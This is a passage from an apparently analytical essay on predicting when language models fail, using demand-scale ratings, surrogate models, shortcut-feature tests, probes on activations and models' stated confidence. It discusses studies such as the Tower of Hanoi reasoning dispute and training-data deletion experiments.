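On new benchmarks, the forest's average lead over the regression is almost the same, but it comes mainly from the reasoning models. For the nine models without built-in reasoning, the regression is never more than 0.017 behind, and for one of them it is ahead. For GPT-4o, the regression scores 0.814 and the forest 0.826. The gap is wider for o1, at 0.607 and 0.710, and is nearly 0.08 for the larger distilled reasoning models. For a model like GPT-4o, one could therefore use the regression and get readable coefficients with only a slightly lower score, though correlated demands would still make those coefficients uncertain.

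The reasoning models are harder to predict on new benchmarks with any of these surrogates. The forest's AUROC for o1 falls from 0.853 on the random split to 0.710. It falls by more than 0.13 for five of the six reasoning models, but by less than 0.06 for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. An average over fifteen models hides the larger drops, which affect the more recent models.

### Too few hard questions

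Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop on new benchmarks to two gaps in the data. The benchmarks occupy different regions of the 19-dimensional space, so leaving one out can remove the only questions with a particular combination of demands. There are also few questions at level 5 or above, and the best models answer many of those correctly. A surrogate for o1, which answered 84% of all the questions correctly, therefore has few failures to train on.

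Both explanations are plausible, especially for a forest, which can't extrapolate beyond the combinations in its data. The researchers predict, but have not yet shown, that better coverage would raise the AUROC on new benchmarks to the level of the random split. If reasoning models fail for reasons that the rubrics don't describe, more questions of the same kinds won't help. One could test the prediction by adding benchmarks to the fitting data a few at a time and checking whether the AUROC on the left-out ones keeps rising.

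Cleaning the data may have made the shortage worse. A person checked 50 questions whose answer keys GPT-4o had judged very inaccurate, and agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6% and was uncertain about the rest. Some of those questions may have had correct answer keys but been too hard for GPT-4o.

The preprint proposes a second rubric for later versions that would divide questions now rated 5+ into levels 5 to 10. Existing ratings would stay valid. The finer scale could distinguish between very hard questions, if the rater can still tell them apart.

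### Correlated scales

Most pairs of scales have low or moderate correlations in these benchmarks. Two pairs have correlations above 0.8, and both include learning and abstraction, paired with logical reasoning in one case and with critical thinking and related skills in the other. Zhou and colleagues argue that two scales are distinct if someone can write a question that demands a lot of one ability and little of the other, even if current benchmarks rarely contain such questions.

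This is a good argument for keeping both scales in the catalogue. It doesn't help a reader work out which of the two demands made a network fail in the existing data, because few questions in those data could distinguish them. The importance rankings look unstable for the same reason. Logical reasoning is the second most important feature for the Llama models but isn't among the top ten for the distilled DeepSeek models. This difference might be a real effect of the DeepSeek models' training in reasoning, or the forests may have used correlated features instead.

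When the researchers kept only questions on which a given demand was at least as high as every other, success fell as that demand rose on every scale except spatial and physical reasoning. They attribute this exception to the benchmarks, which contain few spatial questions. Until benchmarks include more, a network's spatial score is weak evidence of its spatial ability.

### Is GPT-4o predictable because it did the rating?

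GPT-4o rated the questions, and the ratings predict its own success better than any other model's, with an AUROC of 0.882 on the random split. Its ratings might partly reflect its own confidence, as with the self-rated "answerability" feature discussed earlier. But they predict Llama-3.1-405B's success almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.870, which suggests that any such effect is small.

The supplement has a better test, in which other language models rated the same questions.

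| Rater | AUROC for GPT-4o | AUROC for Llama-3.1-405B | Average, random split | Average, left-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.882 | 0.870 | 0.839 | 0.747 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.876 | 0.864 | 0.835 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.803 | 0.714 |

GPT-4o's lead over Llama-3.1-405B is 0.012 with its own ratings, 0.012 with DeepSeek-V3's and 0.011 with the small Llama model's. If GPT-4o came first because its ratings reflected its own confidence, its lead should shrink when another model does the rating. The lead barely changes, so this objection doesn't explain why GPT-4o comes first.

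GPT-4o also comes first with the word embeddings on the random split (0.852), and those contain no ratings. Its lead more likely comes from the cleaning step. The researchers discarded questions on which the graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answers, but did not do the same for the other fourteen models. GPT-4o's scores therefore probably contain fewer grading errors, which makes them easier to predict. Applying the same filter to every model's answers would show how much of the lead remains.

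### Applying the scales to other benchmarks

In the 2026 version, Zhou and colleagues also rated well-known reasoning benchmarks from outside the original twenty. They wanted to explain why some papers conclude that language models can reason and others that they can't. One model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters, shows the problem:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | What the demand ratings show |
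|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Low demands, typically 2 for quantitative and 1 for logical reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Reasoning mostly at levels 3 to 4 |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but high demands on scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning mostly at level 4, with some at 5 |

The model's abilities in quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and abstraction are 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. Given these scores, we would expect high accuracy on GSM8K and a sharp fall from the easier to the harder version of OlymMATH, because the harder version has many more questions at the level where the model's success rate drops fastest. The opposing claims about reasoning are then about different levels of demand.

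This is a weaker test of transfer than the AUROC results because the researchers already knew the accuracies and compared profiles without calculating a forecast. GPQA is the clearest example. Although its lower reasoning demands alone would suggest higher accuracy than on OlymMATH Easy, its accuracy was lower, and its knowledge demands explain the difference. That explanation is sensible, but with 18 demands available, one will often fit any result.

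The size of the last result is also surprising, because abilities of 4.2 to 4.5 imply a success rate of at least about half on level-4 questions, and the model scored 13%. OlymMATH Hard may combine more high demands per question than the questions used to fit the ability curves, or its level-4 questions may be harder. A forest fitted to the original battery could predict a success rate for each of these benchmarks, and publishing such predictions before running a new model would be a much stricter check.

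Zhou and colleagues also used these ratings to criticise the original twenty benchmarks. They required a benchmark to cover a range of levels on every ability it is meant to measure (a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1) and to average below 2 on everything else. None of the twenty met both conditions. For instance, the questions in a civil-service examination meant to test logical reasoning differed mainly in how much applied and social-science knowledge they required. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, but the mixture of demands helps explain why an average score on one benchmark is a poor guide to the score on another.

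## Do the features cause the performance or only accompany it?

A surrogate can predict performance well on new benchmarks even if its features don't make questions hard. Properties of questions often occur together, so a feature with no effect on the network can predict its failures almost as well as the property that causes them.

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) distinguishes models built to predict from models built to explain. A predictive model should give accurate values for new cases, and any association in the data can help. An explanatory model tests whether one thing causes another. The same regression with the same variables can serve either purpose, so a reader can't tell from the formula whether it supports a causal claim or only a predictive one. According to Shmueli, social scientists mostly test causal theories with regressions on observational data, and the causal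 interpretation comes from the theory.

The two aims can also favour different models. For a new instance, the expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected squared error = noise in the score + bias² + variance of the fitted model

Bias is error from using the wrong formula, and variance is error from estimating the formula on a limited sample. Researchers who want an explanation try to keep bias small so that the formula matches the real process. If they only want to predict, they try to minimize the combined error, and a formula that leaves out a real cause sometimes does this best. So if a surrogate's held-out R² improves when a feature is dropped, that is weak evidence that the feature has no effect on the network.

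### How a harmless feature predicts failure

Suppose a network's success depends only on the number of steps a question requires. It solves 90% of two-step questions and 40% of eight-step questions, whatever their length. A test has 500 questions of each kind, and the eight-step questions tend to be longer. All figures in this example are invented.

| | Short text | Long text |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 400 questions, 90% solved | 100 questions, 90% solved |
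| Eight steps | 100 questions, 40% solved | 400 questions, 40% solved |
| Both together | 80% solved | 50% solved |

A surrogate that uses only length predicts 80% success on short questions and 50% on long ones. These predictions are right on average and will stay right for new questions from the same mix. But if someone shortens the long questions without removing any steps, the surrogate predicts that success on them will rise to 80%, but it will stay at 50%.

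Adding the number of steps to the surrogate solves the problem here, because length makes no difference among questions with the same number of steps, but only if the step count is accurate. Suppose a rater puts a random fifth of the questions in the wrong group. Among the questions rated as two-step, the network then solves 87% of the short ones and 65% of the long ones, because more of the long ones really have eight steps. Length seems to lower accuracy by 22 percentage points, although it has no effect, and more data would only make this wrong estimate more precise. Shmueli considers such mismatches between what researchers measure and what their theory is about to be the basic reason why explaining and predicting differ.

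### The Rubber Ruler Test

A direct way to detect a feature that only accompanies performance is to change it while keeping the real causes fixed. With a neural network, it is hard to be sure that the edit leaves the causes unchanged. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) avoids this difficulty by studying optimisation algorithms, some of which provably ignore certain information.

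An optimisation algorithm looks for the point where a function has its lowest value, and here it can learn about the function only by trying points. Some algorithms use only the order of the values, so they consider which of two points is lower but not by how much. Suppose such an algorithm tries four points and gets the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. If the values were instead 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, the order would be the same, so the algorithm would continue in the same way. But the average would rise from 0.40 to 0.65, and other features that depend on the size of the values might change too.

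Surrogates in this field use features of a function's values at a sample of points to predict how well an algorithm will do on that function. If the algorithm uses only the order of the values but the surrogate relies on their size, the surrogate is using a *shortcut feature*, which predicts the score in the data at hand but has no bearing on how the algorithm works.

Tanaka and colleagues used a standard set of 24 functions, each with many variants. They fitted surrogates on 100 variants of each function and tested them on ten other variants of each, 240 in total. The surrogates used 59 features, calculated from 500 sample points per variant, to predict the probability that one order-based algorithm, a version of CMA-ES, would beat another, adaptive Nelder–Mead.

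The researchers then stretched the values of every test function with a random curve ψ:

new value = ψ((value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value))

The curve runs from ψ(0) = 0 to ψ(1) = 1 and has to rise all the way, or it would change the order. To ensure this, the researchers draw random heights at five to eight evenly spaced positions, join them with a smooth line s, and calculate:

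ψ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(s(u)) du / ∫₀¹ exp(s(u)) du

An exponential is always positive, so the integral always grows with t. It therefore distorts the values but preserves their order.

When the researchers reran the two algorithms on the stretched functions, the probability of winning was unchanged on all 240, but 23 of the features changed. The other 36 can't change because they depend only on the positions of the sample points or the order of their values.

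| Features in the surrogate | R² on original functions | R² on stretched functions |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Only the 36 unaffected features | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| All 59, calculated from ranks instead of values | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Only the 23 features changed, so they must have caused the fall in R² from 0.85 to 0.23. With four other random draws of the curves, R² fell further, to between −0.04 and 0.13. The surrogate in the table was a small neural network, but random forests and boosted trees led to the same conclusion.

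The size of the values probably helps a surrogate identify which of the 24 functions it has been given, just as a question's format can reveal its benchmark. The fitting data include other variants of every test function, so identifying the function is a good way to predict which algorithm will win. Permutation importance on the original functions would rank these shortcut features as important, without revealing that they matter only to the surrogate and not to the algorithms.

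### Remedies and what they cost

The surrogate in the table's last row uses features calculated from the ranks of the sampled values, with the lowest ranked 1. Stretching can't change the ranks, so the R² stays at 0.66. This is lower than the 0.85 on the original functions, but ranking removes only information that the algorithms never had.

A surrogate given both versions of the features fitted the original functions about as well as the one with the ordinary features, but its R² on stretched functions was at most 0.25. It still relied on the ordinary features even though better ones were available. Similarly, adding a good measure of reasoning steps to a surrogate doesn't guarantee that it will stop using the word count.

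Ranks are also the wrong choice for algorithms that use the values themselves. Stretching changes how well these algorithms do, and every surrogate for them had a negative R² on stretched functions. Dual Annealing, for example, decides whether to accept a worse point partly by how much worse it is, which ranks don't record. A surrogate's features should therefore contain exactly the information the subject uses. Tanaka and colleagues could apply this rule because they knew how each algorithm works, but nobody has that knowledge of a large neural network.

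Another remedy is data augmentation, which adds a stretched copy of every function to the fitting data. Each function and its copy differ in the size of their values but have the same winner, so size becomes less useful for prediction. In the surrogates that had relied on values, augmentation raised the R² on stretched functions from at most 0.28 to at least 0.53, both for the order-based algorithms and for a second pair that uses order and values. When the same number of unstretched functions was added instead, the R² was at most 0.27, so the gain didn't come from having more data.

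Adding functions means rerunning the algorithms on each one, and it worsens the fit on the original functions, by 0.06 to 0.11 in these surrogates and by up to 0.31 elsewhere. We should expect some loss when part of the original fit came from a shortcut.

Removing a shortcut doesn't make a surrogate general. When Tanaka and colleagues left whole functions out of the fitting data, the median R² was −0.16 or worse in every condition. The comparison between 0.23 and 0.45 also became inconclusive when they allowed for the choice of functions, because there were only 24 functions. The experiment is best read as proof that a surrogate with a high R² can depend heavily on a shortcut, not as an estimate of how often this happens.

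### The same test for a language model

No theorem guarantees that a language model ignores a property of a question, so a researcher has to run the model on both versions. Some edits should leave its success unchanged, such as renaming the people in a word problem or reordering the answer options. Others should change it, such as adding a step while keeping the wording as similar as possible. Comparing the network's results with the surrogate's predictions then gives four possible outcomes:

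| | The surrogate's prediction changes | The surrogate's prediction stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The network's success rate changes | The feature may be a real cause, if the changes match | The surrogate misses a cause |
| The network's success rate stays the same | The surrogate relies on a shortcut feature | The surrogate correctly ignores the edit |

A property that should be irrelevant to a task may still affect how a network performs on it. Long irrelevant descriptions made GPT-4o-mini worse at school maths problems even though they didn't change the mathematics, so text length isn't merely a shortcut feature for this network. A proof shows what is irrelevant for the order-based algorithms, but for a network this has to be tested, and the answer may change with the next model.

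Zhou and colleagues describe SVAMP (2021), an early set of elementary maths problems made by simple rewrites of existing ones. Earlier systems' failures on these problems showed that some of their previous success had depended on familiar templates. The problems mostly rate around level 1 on the demand scales, so difficult mathematics is unlikely to explain the failures.

Edits rarely change only one feature. Adding a step usually adds words, so the researcher needs a control version with the same number of extra words but no extra step. The researcher also needs to run the original questions twice, because a network can change its answer even when the question stays the same. Suppose that, among 200 questions, the network solves 30 only in the original version and 10 only in the edited one. Its success rate has fallen by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3. That is precise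 enough to detect an effect of this size, but not to compare it closely with a surrogate's forecast.

### Deleting facts from the training data

Editing the question can't change how often a fact appeared in the network's training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured this feature by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about the poet Dante's birthplace, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. On a set of trivia questions, BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, correctly answered 25% of the questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

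The cause might instead be the subject's fame, since famous people appear in more documents of every kind. Kandpal and colleagues therefore also counted documents that mention only the subject or only the answer. Both counts correlated with accuracy overall, but not among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. This suggests that these counts predicted accuracy mainly because they rise with the number of documents that mention both, as length rises with steps in the example above.

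Questions about rare facts might also be harder. To check this, the researchers measured how accurately people answered the questions with the relevant text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rare questions are probably not harder to understand. This is weaker evidence about how hard the facts are to remember, because the people could look them up.

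In a follow-up experiment, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then picked 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did significantly worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions that originally had few.

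This is good evidence that the documents cause correct answers, though the size of the effect is less certain. The deletions removed about 30% of the collection, so the second model also had about 30% less training. If less training made the model worse in general, accuracy would still fall mainly on questions with many documents, because the first model could rarely answer the others. Kandpal and colleagues report that the second model was only slightly worse overall, so less training is unlikely to explain a large drop. Training a third model after random deletions of the same size would have tested this directly.

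The deletions were also imprecise. In a sample of 300 documents that the method counted as relevant, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some. The experiment therefore shows that these documents matter as a group, but not that counting joint mentions is the best way to measure a network's exposure to a fact.

### The dispute over puzzle size

Researchers can change the size of a puzzle without changing its rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, used four kinds of puzzle. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. Every reasoning model tested, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell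 to nearly zero accuracy beyond a certain puzzle size, which differed between models. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models fail to develop general problem-solving skills for planning.

Size clearly caused the failures, since the researchers changed it themselves. The dispute is about why. A larger puzzle also needs a longer answer, because the shortest solution for N disks has 2ᴺ − 1 moves. Suppose a model makes slips at a constant rate and solves the five-disk puzzle 95% of the time. The exponential accuracy rule from the beginning then predicts a steep fall even if no single move gets harder:

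| Disks | Moves | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95% |
| 7 | 127 | 81% |
| 8 | 255 | 66% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 18% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.1% |

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes a similar argument. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a trivial rule, so the number of moves measures how much a model has to write out but is a poor measure of how hard the solution is to find. In a preliminary test, the critics asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 all did this with very high accuracy.

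Asking the model for a program removes the long answer, but it also changes the task. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise, so a model can reproduce one from memory without planning. Shojaee and colleagues reject tool use on these puzzles for the same reason.

In a revised version of their paper, they also answer the argument about length. The models failed long before they ran out of space. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. The constant slip rate in the table doesn't fit the results well either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost perfectly, so at a constant slip rate it would have solved roughly two thirds of the eight-disk puzzles. But almost none of the eight-disk solutions it tried in its reasoning were correct, so something besides the number of moves must have made the larger puzzle harder.

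Other evidence from the paper fits both explanations. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or for a puzzle with checkers didn't help them. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a failure to follow logical steps. But if the problem is writing out hundreds of moves without a mistake, knowing the algorithm wouldn't help much.

Comparing different puzzles shows that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, and the two sides largely agree on this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list the 31 moves for five disks, but failed at an 11-move puzzle in which three actors and their agents cross a river. The critics say this is because a planning puzzle requires real choices at each step. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large river-crossing puzzles are rare in the training data.

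In the river puzzle, size also had a hidden confounder, because puzzles with more than five pairs had no solution. That many pairs need a boat that holds four people, but the boat in those puzzles held only three. The revised paper drops them.

A follow-up paper, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), tested a model on the Tower of Hanoi with three to ten disks, in stages, so that no single answer had to contain every move. The model still could not solve puzzles above a certain size. This is some evidence that answer length is not the only cause, although mistakes can also add up over several stages.

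Zhou and colleagues rated the four puzzles on their demand scales. Reasoning demands stayed at about levels 2 to 4 while volume varied widely, and they conclude that volume is the main reason for the collapse. The ratings can't establish this, because other things that rise with the size of the puzzle could also explain the collapse, such as the number of disks whose positions the model has to track. Volume is an estimate of how long a competent person would need, so it rises with size almost by definition.

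An experiment could separate these causes by asking for the next 31 moves from positions with five, eight and ten disks. Every answer would then have the same length, so length could not explain a fall in accuracy. Asking for 31, 100 and 255 moves with ten disks would isolate the effect of length.

The problem sizes at which these models failed are a poor guide to where current models would fail. In METR's tests, later agents completed software tasks that take people many hours. Those agents had tools, though, so their success doesn't show whether a model can write out a thousand moves unaided.

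### Do demand profiles explain failures causally?

In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues say that demand profiles allow causal explanation. If a system with an ability of 2 fails a question that demands 4, they attribute the failure to insufficient ability. They also suggest asking what would happen if the demand were lower. Microsoft's summary of the work, *ADeLe*, makes the milder claim that linking results to demands explains differences in performance.

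The surrogate's success on new benchmarks supports the causal claim, because shortcuts often stop working there. But the data come from existing questions, with whatever combinations of demands their writers gave them, and a feature that merely accompanies the real cause can do so in many benchmarks. The surrogate that predicts best is also the random forest, which can use any association. The formula that compares each ability with its demand is closest to the causal claim but predicts less well.

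The explanation is also partly circular. An ability score of 2 summarises how the system did on other questions at each level of demand, so saying that it fails a level-4 question because its ability is too low means little more than that it usually fails questions with that rating. This helps forecast performance but doesn't identify what the system lacks.

One check in the supplement resembles half of a Rubber Ruler Test. The researchers reordered the answer options in 200 multiple-choice questions, an edit that shouldn't matter, and had GPT-4o rate the questions again. Its ratings hardly changed for most features. The average agreement was 0.92, where 1 means identical, and the lowest was 0.74, for everyday knowledge. The check omits the other half of the test, which is to give the reordered questions to the subject networks and see whether their success also stays the same.

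OMEGA, a collection of maths problems, includes a group with familiar and unfamiliar versions. According to Zhou and colleagues, the two versions differ little in their demands except in atypicality, and they use this difference to explain why models do worse on the unfamiliar ones. This comparison is more convincing than a correlation across mixed benchmarks because it is closer to a controlled experiment, but the versions may also differ in ways that no scale measures.

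Experiments from other studies partly support two of the scales, volume and atypicality. Chaining maths problems together made GPT-4o do much worse. This increases volume without making the arithmetic harder, though each problem also needed the previous answer. The deletion experiment by Kandpal and colleagues shows that exposure in training matters, but they counted documents about the fact, whereas atypicality concerns how rare the question is.

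To test the reasoning and knowledge scales directly, a researcher would need pairs of questions that differ by one level on a single demand. A rater would confirm that the other demands match, and the researcher would compare the change in the network's success with the change the surrogate predicts. Zhou and colleagues propose writing new questions that vary the reasoning demands while holding features such as volume constant, and those questions would suit this test.

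### From a cause in the input to a mechanism in the network

Even a perfectly controlled edit shows only that changing the input changes the score. Suppose a network succeeds less often when steps are added to the questions and nothing else is changed. The network might occasionally make an error at any step, lose track of earlier results, or stop reasoning too soon. A surrogate could fit the scores equally well in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Checking each step would help with errors, and writing down intermediate results would help with losing track, but neither would help much if the network stops reasoning too soon.

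The puzzle study contains a hint of the last mechanism. As the puzzles grew, the models wrote longer reasoning, but near the size where accuracy collapsed they began to write less, even though they were well below their output limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The accuracy curve alone can't show whether stopping early caused the failures or the models stopped because they were already failing.

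METR's experiment with renamed files shows that an input feature can affect performance without revealing the mechanism. Renaming the files helped o1 because the new prompt no longer gave it a misleading phrase to search for, which the researchers learned by reading what o1 had done. A surrogate fitted to the two versions would give meaningless file names a positive coefficient, so it would predict an improvement on other tasks with renamed files, even where the original prompt had never misled the model.

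## When is this more useful than asking the network or reading its internals?

Instead of using a performance surrogate, one can predict whether a network will answer correctly by asking it how confident it is or by training a *probe*. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts success from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the question.

| Method | Access needed | Cost of one new question | Can a person read a reason from it? |
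|---|---|---|---|
| Readable surrogate | Past scores and the question's features | Counting or rating the features | Yes, if the model is small enough |
| Stated confidence | Permission to send the network a prompt | At least one extra reply | Only if the reply includes one, and it may not be the real reason |
| Probe | Past scores and the network's activations | One pass over the question, with no answer written | No |

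How much compute a surrogate needs depends on the input properties it uses. Counting words takes almost no compute, but rating a question on the 18 demand scales of Zhou and colleagues takes 18 separate judgements by a large language model. If the question is short, letting the subject network answer it may take less compute than rating it.

Fitting a probe takes little computing time once the activations have been collected. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) spent about 160 hours of graphics-processor time collecting answers and activations from six models, but fitting a probe took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. A surrogate needs the same scored answers, so it requires much of the same collection time. Access is a larger obstacle for probes, because outsiders can't read the activations of a network that its developer offers only as an online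 service.

### Inside and outside the training data

Cencerrado and colleagues compared all three approaches on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe uses the activations at the last token of the question, from one layer of the network. Let μ₁ be the average activations over training questions that the network answered correctly, and μ₀ the average over those it got wrong. A new question with activations h gets the score:

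score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where w = μ₁ − μ₀ and μ = (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2

The score is positive when h lies closer to the average success than to the average failure.

The surrogates were a logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, each given a separate model's embedding of the question's text (3,072 numbers). For stated confidence, the researchers asked each network how likely it was to answer correctly, from 0 to 100%. The probes and surrogates learned only from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six networks (calculated from the paper's separate results).

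| Test questions | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

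The boosted trees beat the probe for all six networks on new trivia questions, but the probe was best for all six on birth years and cities, where the trees lost most of their advantage over guessing. This suggests that the trees had learned patterns specific to the trivia questions. The networks' stated confidence was usually poor, but on simple arithmetic Llama 3.3 70B's own estimates reached 0.913, against 0.835 for the probe.

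Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a transferable signal about the network's competence that the wording of the question lacks. The transfer is well supported, but the claim about wording is weaker, because embeddings are only one way to describe a question. Embeddings also failed on new benchmarks in the demand-scale study, where readable ratings did much better. Cencerrado and colleagues tested no readable features, so a feature such as how often a town appears in the training data might transfer as well as the probe.

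The probes in the GSM8K row were trained on trivia, so that row doesn't show that failures in mathematics are unpredictable either. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on mathematics. For a small Qwen model specialised in mathematics, the probes' average AUROC over three sets of problems was 0.84. A regression on the words in the question reached 0.64, and one on the question's length alone reached 0.61.

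Linear probes did worse when the network reasoned for longer. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A small nonlinear classifier on the same kind of activations still reached 0.76, so the activations held some of the information in a form that a linear probe couldn't use. The AUROC for length as a predictor also fell, from 0.62 to 0.46.

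Length and word frequencies are weak baselines, though, and even they sometimes predict better than the linear probe. For one general-purpose Qwen model, length alone reached 0.73 and the probe 0.68. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test step counts or demand ratings, which would be a fairer measure of what readable features can do in mathematics.

### Do networks have private information about their failures?

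If a network had special access to its own weaknesses, its confidence should predict its success better than a description of the question does. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) allows a direct comparison. Before each question, Moran and Whiting asked 20 language models to say yes or no to whether they could answer it. For one representative model on each benchmark, they asked this 20 times per question and used the share of "yes" replies as the model's confidence.

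They compare this with a logistic regression on 19 features of the question's text, including its length, reading level and number of answer options, whether it contains a negation or mathematical notation, and whether it is a "what", "how" or "why" question. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the representative model was right. The last column uses the average of all the models' single yes-or-no judgements.

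| Benchmark and model | Own judgement | 19 question features | Average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.662 | 0.532 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.742 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.630 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.543 | 0.657 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.564 | 0.728 |
| SQuAD without passages, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.536 | 0.750 |
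| SQuAD without passages, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.502 | 0.751 |

The question features beat the model's own judgement in three of the seven rows, but two of those margins are 0.003 and 0.004, too small to matter with at most 1,000 questions per benchmark. The third win, which is large, is on LegalBench, a collection of different legal tasks, where features such as length may identify the task. In the other four rows the model's judgement is ahead by 0.05 to 0.23, even though the regression learned from graded answers and the model received no such feedback. So the models' judgements contain information that these 19 shallow features miss.

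But this information seems to be about the question rather than the particular model. In six of the seven rows, the average of all the models predicts a model's success better than that model's own judgement does. This may be partly because averaging over different models also removes noise.

A second test avoids that problem. Moran and Whiting took pairs of models and checked whether the more confident one did better on a given question. The rank correlation was only 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, and it vanished among pairs with similar overall accuracy. It persisted on MATH, but the researchers found that reasoning models were often solving the problem when they were supposed to be judging it. Attempting the problem is a good basis for confidence, but it takes about as much computation as answering.

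Activations might still contain information that is missing from a network's stated confidence. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), a Qwen and a Llama model learned to predict success from the question alone, and each predicted the other's success about as well as its own.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. On the full test sets, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. One reason is that two models are usually right or wrong together, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a signal that helps predict one model's success also helps predict the other's.

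The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on questions where the two models' results differed. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its success better in all nine comparisons. The gain was modest, at 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC in a version that added a larger fourth model. There was no gain in mathematics.

The restriction to disagreements makes that gain hard to translate into everyday use. If one model is right whenever the other is wrong, any information in the second model's activations about its own success is misleading about the first model's. The result is still reasonable evidence that activations contain information specific to each model, perhaps about whether it recalled the fact. Ashuach and colleagues found that the advantage is absent in the early layers and grows in the later ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

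In mathematics, most of what current probes can detect about a coming failure seems to be available to any capable reader of the question. This is fairly encouraging for a surrogate, because better input features could in principle capture the same information. On factual questions, failure depends partly on what the particular network has learned, which can't be determined from the wording alone.

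### Rejecting the questions a network can't handle

A user can use any of these predictions to decide which questions to give the network. The benchmark of predictors by Pacchiardi and colleagues measures how well this works. The user chooses an error tolerance, such as 10%, and rejects every question whose predicted success falls below a cut-off. The cut-off is the lowest one that keeps the network's error rate on the remaining questions within the tolerance, and the share of questions that remain is the *predictably valid region*.

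Suppose a network answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, and a surrogate sorts the questions into four groups (invented figures):

| Predicted success | Questions | Correct answers | Error rate if the user accepts this group and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 30 | 29 | 3% |
| 0.85 | 20 | 17 | 8% |
| 0.70 | 30 | 21 | 16% |
| 0.40 | 20 | 8 | 25% |

With a tolerance of 20%, the user can accept the first three groups, so the region covers 80% of the questions. It shrinks to 50% with a tolerance of 10% and to 30% with a tolerance of 5%.

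A more accurate network might answer 85 of 100 questions correctly, with a surrogate that predicts 0.85 for every question. A user who tolerates a 20% error rate can accept all of its answers, so this network is the better choice for them. A user who tolerates only 10% or 5% can accept none of them, because the surrogate doesn't separate the 15 failures from the rest.

Pacchiardi and colleagues found such reversals among real pairs of networks and predictors. With their baseline predictors, the regions were fairly large at a tolerance of 20%, far smaller at 10% and 5%, and close to zero for every pair at stricter tolerances. The regions were also smaller on a second benchmark that the predictors had not been trained on.

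The measure deliberately combines the network's accuracy with how well the surrogate predicts its failures. A network that always fails is perfectly predictable, so it would rank first if only the surrogate were scored. Because the measure includes accuracy, a large region may reflect an accurate network more than a good surrogate, so the AUROC is worth reporting alongside it.

Strict tolerances also require a lot of data. In the example, the first group has one error in 30, which is compatible with a true error rate as high as 17%. Even a group with no errors needs 59 questions before one can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 5%. A user should also check the error rate on questions not used to choose the cut-off.

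### Where a readable surrogate is the better tool

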